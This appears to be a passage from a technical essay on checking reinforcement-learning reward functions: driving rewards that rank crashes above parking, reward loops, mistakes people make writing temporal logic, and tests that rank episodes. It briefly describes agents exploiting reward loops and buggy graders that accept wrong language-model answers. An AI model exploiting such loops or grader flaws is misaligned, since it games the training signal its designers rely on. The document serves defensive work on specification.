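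Once somebody has described the two trips, a computer can check the inequality instantly. On the auditors' assumptions, seven of the nine rewards they tested would fail. A fixed discount factor changes the totals but keeps the inequality linear. A required indifference point also gives a linear constraint, so a designer could state several preferences and use a standard solver to find weights that satisfy them all, or to show that none exist. CaRL's reward multiplies its penalties instead of adding them, so the inequality isn't linear in those factors, but a tool could still calculate and compare the returns.

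The method would also have helped participant P23 in the gridworld experiment, who set the reward for being hungry but not thirsty too high, at 0.5. The estimated step counts for staying at the water and for fetching food nine steps away give this condition for a reward [a, b, c, d]:

0.30a − 0.53b + 0.02c + 0.20d > 0

With P23's other three values, the condition holds only if b is below about 0.38. A tool would need one such inequality for each distance, and the farthest food sets the strictest limit.

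Tasks written as logical formulas still need this comparison. Suppose the task is to "reach the goal" with "no collision". A parked car and a crashed car both fail. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, they tie, so setting off is worthwhile at any chance of success above zero. SPECTRL's graded scores can even rank the crash higher. A car parked a kilometre from its goal scores 1 − 1,000 = −999, while one that hits an obstacle halfway scores 1 − 500 = −499. Jothimurugan and colleagues adjust these scores further to build the final reward, so a tool should compare trips under the compiled reward.

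Berducci and colleagues also define a separate metric for comparing agents, which does rank the trips correctly. It gives 1 point for safety, half a point for reaching the target and up to a quarter for comfort. A parked car gets at least 1, while a car that crashes halfway gets at most 0.25. Leaving comfort aside, two successful trips and one crash score the same as three trips spent parked, so the metric is still far too lenient on crashes for real traffic.

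A tool can find reward loops by searching a reward machine for cycles with a positive total reward. Suppose the taxi's designer adds 0.5 points for each pickup, and passengers may get out anywhere. The taxi can then repeatedly pick up the same passenger and let them out, earning more in three rounds than the one point for reaching the station. A standard graph algorithm finds this cycle immediately. SPECTRL would prevent the loop because its task monitor has no cycles except transitions from a state to itself, so the agent can't collect credit for the same sub-goal twice. Potential-based shaping has a similar effect, which *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes to the restricted form of the shaping term.

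The shortest loop is a single state where the agent earns points for every step it stays. In Wang's driving reward, keeping clear of other vehicles earns 7.5 points per second and arriving earns 100, so 14 seconds on an empty road are worth more than arriving. A tool could report this figure next to the six-minute time limit, and the designer would probably see the problem. The tool should only issue a warning, because some tasks require repeating something useful. In Hungry Thirsty, for example, the agent should keep returning to the food.

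Duplicated terms are harder to find. A checker that simplifies the formula and lists the measurements each term uses would have caught the misprint in Knox's slides, where two sidewalk terms cancel and no term measures overlap with the other lane. It would not detect that CIRL's penalties for collisions and for driving in the oncoming lane partly penalise the same danger, because they use different measurements. A tool could look for terms that rise and fall together in recorded trips, but a person would have to decide whether they measure the same outcome.

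Some analyses also work on rewards written in ordinary code. Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs to find those it handles wrongly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing graders for language models before training and comparing strict with lenient versions. It found that realistic bugs made graders accept whole groups of wrong answers in mathematics, coding and tool-use tasks.

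For rules that block forbidden actions, *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) recommends a check that takes even less work: replaying the untrained model's attempts to see whether the rules block anything the user asked for. Across travel, banking and office work, the replay found five tasks with these false alarms and identified the rule responsible for each. Of 71 training attempts that had succeeded but apparently broken a rule, 26 were false alarms. Replay and fuzzing check only the cases that are run, whereas a search of a finite diagram checks every case.

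### CARLA's reward in a checkable notation

Here is Dosovitskiy and colleagues' published reward, rewritten in an invented notation. Question marks stand for details that their description omits. The three trips follow the auditors' assumptions, except that damage is the impulse of a 1,500 kg car stopping from 60 km/h, where the auditors used 1.

```
measure distance            : m       # left to the goal
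measure speed               : km/h
measure damage              : ?
measure sidewalk, opposite  : share of the car, 0 to 1

reward
  +1        point per m      fall in distance
  +0.05     point per km/h   rise in speed
  -0.00002  point per ?      rise in damage
  -2        points           rise in sidewalk from 0 to 1
  -2        points           rise in opposite from 0 to 1

end when goal or collision or time > route / (10 km/h)
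step      ?
discount  ?

trip parked:   nothing changes
trip crash:    distance 1000 -> 500, speed 0 -> 60,
               damage 0 -> 1500 kg * 60 km/h, opposite 0 -> 1
trip success:  distance 1000 -> 0, speed 0 -> 60
prefer success over parked, parked over crash
```

The checker would first reject the file because of the question marks. For the step length, the paper contains a clue elsewhere: it equates 10 million steps with about 12 days of driving at ten frames per second, which implies steps of 0.1 seconds. The comment in the released code implies that damage is in kg·cm/s. Setting the discount factor to 1, as the auditors did in their calculation, completes the file. The checker might then report:

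```
converted  damage weight = -0.002 points per kg*m/s
passed     success (1003) over parked (0)
FAILED     parked (0) over crash (451)
           needs a damage weight below -0.02004
warning    every term is a change: the return depends
           only on the first and last states
```

The designer can calculate a repair from the failed preference. The crash earns 501 points before the damage penalty and has an impulse of 25,000 kg·m/s, so the penalty must exceed 501 / 25,000 = 0.02004 points per kg·m/s, ten times the current weight. A penalty just above that would make the crash score only slightly lower than staying parked. If the designer also required 1,000 km per collision, the penalty would have to be about 40 points per kg·m/s, or 20,000 times the current weight.

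The result also depends on which trips the designer declares. If the car instead hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 30 km/h after 500 metres, the impulse is only 625 kg·m/s. The penalty would have to be about 0.8 points per kg·m/s, 400 times its current value, to rank that trip below staying parked.

The warning concerns something the driving audit did not mention. All five terms in CARLA's reward, not just the lane and sidewalk terms, are changes in some quantity. Without discounting, the return therefore depends only on where the car finishes, its final speed and lane position, and the damage it has accumulated, not on how long the trip took. The whole reward has the form of potential-based shaping, with no separate task reward. If a designer moved all five terms to a shaping block and the compiler set the final potential to zero, every trip from the same starting point would have the same return.

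Discounting gives the intermediate steps a little weight. At the likely γ of 0.99, the agent loses 0.02 points for each step it spends entirely in the opposite lane, as much as it would lose for being two metres further from the goal.

A checker could also convert each penalty into another quantity, such as metres of progress. The 60 km/h crash would be equivalent to losing 50 metres, and hitting the pedestrian to losing 1.25 metres. Knox and colleagues suggest using money as the common unit, because there is otherwise no obvious way to weigh the attributes of driving against each other. If a kilometre of progress is worth a dollar, the penalty in CARLA's reward is 5 cents for the crash and about an eighth of a cent for hitting the pedestrian. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Even if only one such collision in a hundred were fatal, the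 expected deaths alone would cost $116,000 per collision, equivalent to a penalty of 116 million points.

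## Flaws that a restricted language leaves in place, and errors it adds

Seven of the nine driving rewards in the crash comparison score crashing higher than staying parked, and most of the seven are short weighted sums that nearly any reward language could express. Five of the seven came from groups that told Knox and colleagues they had started with a linear reward function and adjusted its weights or terms by hand. The two groups whose rewards passed had worked the same way. The flaw is in the size of the weights, so a language that restricts only the form of a reward would have allowed the rewards that failed as well as those that passed.

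A compulsory check might have stopped the seven reward functions. If training could not start until the designer had ranked a crash, a parked car and a successful trip, and the reward agreed with that ranking, all seven would have needed changes. This check doesn't need a special language, since a few lines of Python can make the same comparison.

### What a checker cannot know

A reward function that ranks a crash below staying parked can still favour a policy that almost always crashes. On the auditors' one-kilometre route, CARLA's reward needs a collision penalty above 501 points to produce that ranking. With a penalty of 502, a crash returns −1, staying parked 0 and success 1,003. Setting off then scores higher on average than staying parked if the car arrives on more than one trip in 1,004, even if it crashes on all the others.

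Although a tool can calculate that figure, a person has to decide what figure would be acceptable. If a designer says that one crash every 100 metres is tolerable, a solver will find weights to match. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a reward matches the interests of the people it affects. For driving, they list passengers, taxi companies, regulators, cyclists and local residents, among others, and add that the right weights may differ between regions.

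Attributes can still be missing for a similar reason. A language could require an entry for each of the auditors' eight attributes of driving, as it would for the discount factor, but a designer in a hurry can enter a weight of zero. An omission can be even harder to notice in a logical formula. If the formula only requires the car to reach the station without a collision, driving there on the sidewalk satisfies it as well as driving on the road.

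The Hungry Thirsty experiment comes closest to testing a very restricted language. Participants set only four numbers, so they had no units to confuse, no stored variables, and no way to reward the agent for being in a particular place. Booth and colleagues noted that this limited the opportunities for shaping. More than half of the participants still submitted a reward that was wrong in some layouts, mostly after scoring the states one at a time. A language of goals and constraints should prevent this particular mistake because its users don't assign a score to each state.

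A checker also cannot detect whether a reward suits only one learning algorithm. Two of the gridworld rewards rank policies identically, yet in one setting Q-learning scored far higher with one than with the other. Any analysis that compares how rewards rank trips will treat these two as equivalent. A language with separate blocks for the task and for shaping would at least show which block a designer had changed. Knox and colleagues consider trial and error appropriate for tuning shaping, and for correcting the task reward after an agent's behaviour has changed the designer's idea of success. They object to changing the task reward just to help an algorithm learn.

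### Measurements outside the language

Signal temporal logic (STL) extends temporal logic to numerical measurements and time limits, so it can express a rule such as "stay at least two metres from other cars for the next ten seconds". *ReasonSTL* (2026) gives a standard definition of its basic statements. Each one relies on a function μ that turns the state s into a number, and it is true at time k when

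μ(sₖ) ≥ 0

The logic does not restrict how the program calculates μ. For the two-metre rule, μ would be the gap to the nearest car minus 2. Suppose the simulator measures that gap from centre to centre. Two cars 4.5 metres long that touch nose to tail have centres 4.5 metres apart, so μ is 2.5 and the rule counts as satisfied even though the cars have collided.

Benchmarks have had faults of this kind. Some versions of Ant read contact forces as zero, so any rule limiting those forces would always have held. In AntMaze, the program moved the goal too early. A formula for "reach the goal" would still have been correct, and a comparison of trips described by hand would have passed, so only a comparison that runs the simulator can expose the fault.

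### Mistakes in writing temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a small language that adds a few operators, chiefly "always", "eventually", "next" and "until", to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022, *Little Tricky Logic*) came to doubt the common assumption among researchers that people who know LTL understand what they write in it. Their doubts began when two of them attended a talk on robot planning, where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to LTL.

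The earlier study first had 90 students write and answer questions about LTL, then used the questions that had exposed the most misunderstandings to test three further groups. The first three rows of the table come from that study. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later tested students and specialists in Britain and the United States in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*.

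| Group | People | Wrong answers when writing a formula | Wrong answers when explaining one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | 57 | 47% | 23% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 29 | 28% | 15% |
| Logic students, 2022 | 11 | 47% | 24% |
| Students of self-programming agents, 2023 | 22 | 21% | 16% |
| Same course, 2024 | 18 | 25% | 16% |
| Researchers at or linked to a logic symposium, 2023 | 24 | 34% | 20% |
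| Embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 31 | 66% | 48% |
| Same course, after the lecture | 24 | 63% | 39% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so small differences between rows mean little. The rates probably also overstate errors in ordinary work, because the researchers picked questions likely to expose mistakes and participants generally worked without tools that check a formula's meaning. However, the formulas were tiny, usually involving about three coloured lights, and real tasks have many more parts.

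In the first study, the most common mistake when writing formulas was leaving out "always". For example, a designer might write "if the light is red, the car is stopped". Without "always" in front, this formula applies only to the first moment of the trip, so a car that starts from a parking space satisfies it immediately, even if it then runs every red light.

Another mistake came from 14 people in the second study, some of them from the symposium group. Asked to say that a red light is on exactly once, they wrote

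eventually (red and next (always not red))

This formula requires the light to be on at some moment and to stay off afterwards, but it doesn't restrict what happens earlier. A light that goes on, off, on and then off for good satisfies it. Under the same formula, a delivery robot that should ring a doorbell exactly once could ring it many times, as long as it eventually stopped.

People also misunderstand "until". In LTL, "x until y" requires y to happen eventually, which half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 got wrong. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a second confusion, over whether x must stop when y begins. In standard LTL it need not, so a robot that must hold a parcel until it reaches the depot may keep holding it there. *Little Tricky Logic* itself wrongly states that no sequence of events can satisfy "(always red) until not red".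 Any sequence that starts with the light off satisfies it, because "until" requires nothing of its left side if the right side already holds.

A program can easily find some of these errors. For a light that alternates between on and off, two people wrote a formula meaning "always (on, and off at the next step)". This requires the light to be both on and off at the second step, so a consistency check would reject it. The doorbell formula is consistent, so it would pass. For STL, *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes checking a set of requirements for consistency efficiently as an open problem. It also warns that language models make mistakes when they translate requirements into logic, so a person still has to check the result.

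### Mistakes in checking a finished specification

People are not reliable at judging specifications either. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods (the use of mathematical logic to specify and check systems), to judge specifications for a robot team in a simple game of capture the flag. A specification was valid only if every plan that satisfied it won the game. For each of 30 cases, participants could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed a losing plan.

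Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants answered "valid" more often than not, both for valid specifications and for those that allowed a loss. Approving a specification that allows a loss is the more dangerous error, since an agent may find the losing plan that the reviewer overlooked.

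Neither translating the symbols into English nor drawing the specification as a decision tree significantly improved accuracy. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed their logical specifications were easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

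In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people by making them work through examples. Fifty-five people judged whether specifications guaranteed that a robot would reach its target without being tagged. Two groups had to draw three winning routes before answering "valid", or one losing route before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, a program rejected any route that broke the specification. A control group answered without drawing routes.

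| Condition | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, though drawing routes nearly doubled the time. Guessing would score 50%. Three winning routes are weak evidence that every route wins, and drawing them may have distracted participants from the losing ones. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and looking for a way it could get tagged. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could do this search and show people routes that only just satisfy the specification.

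Most participants in both experiments were volunteers from the general public, and reward designers would probably do better. Neither experiment asked people to judge the same task written as ordinary code, so the results don't show that logic is harder to check than Python. But they undermine the idea that reviewers can approve a specification just by reading it if it is short and formal.

### The case for ordinary code

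Some rewards need a general-purpose language. A grader for a coding model has to run the programs the model writes, and a driving reward may have to find the shortest route on a road map. A restricted language can let designers call outside functions for such work, but then the checker can't examine the complicated part of the reward, as with μ in STL.

Researchers already have good tools for ordinary code. Version control made it possible to trace changes to benchmark rewards, and users reported the missing contact forces on a public issue tracker. In the electric-car project, tests keep repaired defects from returning. A new language would need equivalents of these tools, and its compiler could contain mistakes. For example, the last-step fault in the published HPRS formula affects every reward that uses the formula. But correcting a compiler mistake once fixes it in every reward generated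 afterwards.

Supporters of restricted languages can fairly answer that general tools don't test whether a reward describes the right task. But designers can add that test to any reward code. They record a few episodes, rank them, and require the returns to come out in the same order:

```python
def test_ranking():
    assert total("success") > total("parked") > total("crash")

def test_risk():
    # a crash must outweigh 1,000 successful trips
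    loss = total("parked") - total("crash")
    gain = total("success") - total("parked")
    assert loss > 1000 * gain

def test_comfort():
    assert total("smooth_trip") > total("jerky_trip")
```

`total` runs a recorded episode through the reward function and adds up the rewards. The last test compares two trips that differ only in how smoothly the car drives. A reward with no term for comfort gives both trips the same return and fails the test, so ranked episodes can reveal a missing attribute. Without discounting, CARLA's published reward would fail all three tests.

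*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* provides some evidence that ranked episodes help designers. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of the Lunar Lander reward to match an expert's preferences. The expert, one of the researchers, had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and the practitioners watched 15 of them. After every change, all eleven saw each clip's return. Six also saw the coefficient, a single score for agreement with the expert.

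Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% in the group without it. With five or six people per group, the size of the difference is very uncertain (the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points). Still, the comparison suggests that a test suite should report how well the reward agrees with the rankings overall, as well as a table of returns. The work was slow in both groups, averaging 44 adjustments per person with the coefficient and 50 without it. The study assumed that the eight measurements were sufficient, so it didn't test whether people would notice a missing one.

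### What each approach would have caught

The table compares a restricted language with ordinary code and a suite of ranked episodes. The restricted language checks units, required fields and loops, but doesn't require ranked trips. The verdicts come from applying each approach to the audited examples, and nobody has tested them experimentally.

| Flaw | Restricted language | Ordinary code with ranked episodes |
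|---|---|---|
| Crash scores above staying parked | Missed | Caught |
| Too much risk accepted | Missed | Caught if someone states a limit |
| Missing attribute | Missed | Caught if two episodes differ in it |
| Reward valid only in some layouts | Missed | Caught if an episode has the difficult layout |
| Wrong measurement in the simulator | Missed | Caught if the test runs the simulator |
| Reward loop | Caught | Caught if an episode contains the loop |
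| Final potential not zero | Prevented | Caught if it changes a ranking |
| Mixed units | Caught | Caught if they change a ranking |
| Discount factor missing from the paper | Caught if researchers publish the file | Missed |
| Reward tuned to one algorithm | Missed | Missed |

The ranked episodes do better on the most serious driving flaws, but nearly every entry in their column depends on someone thinking of the right case. Booth and colleagues cite He and Dragan's work on a tool that finds environments where a reward encourages the wrong behaviour. In Hungry Thirsty, such a tool might have shown participants the layout with distant food.

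Ranking also misses errors that don't change the order. In the electric-car project, the detour penalty was almost zero but the direct route still scored higher, so the code would have passed a test that only compared the two routes. A check on units would have rejected it. The language model's reward for every forward step ranks a successful episode above standing still, so a designer who recorded only those two episodes would approve it. A search for loops would show that the agent can also earn reward by walking in circles.

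A project can combine the two approaches in Python. A library can check units and generate shaping terms from a potential function, while the designer writes the rest of the reward as ordinary code and tests the total reward against ranked episodes.
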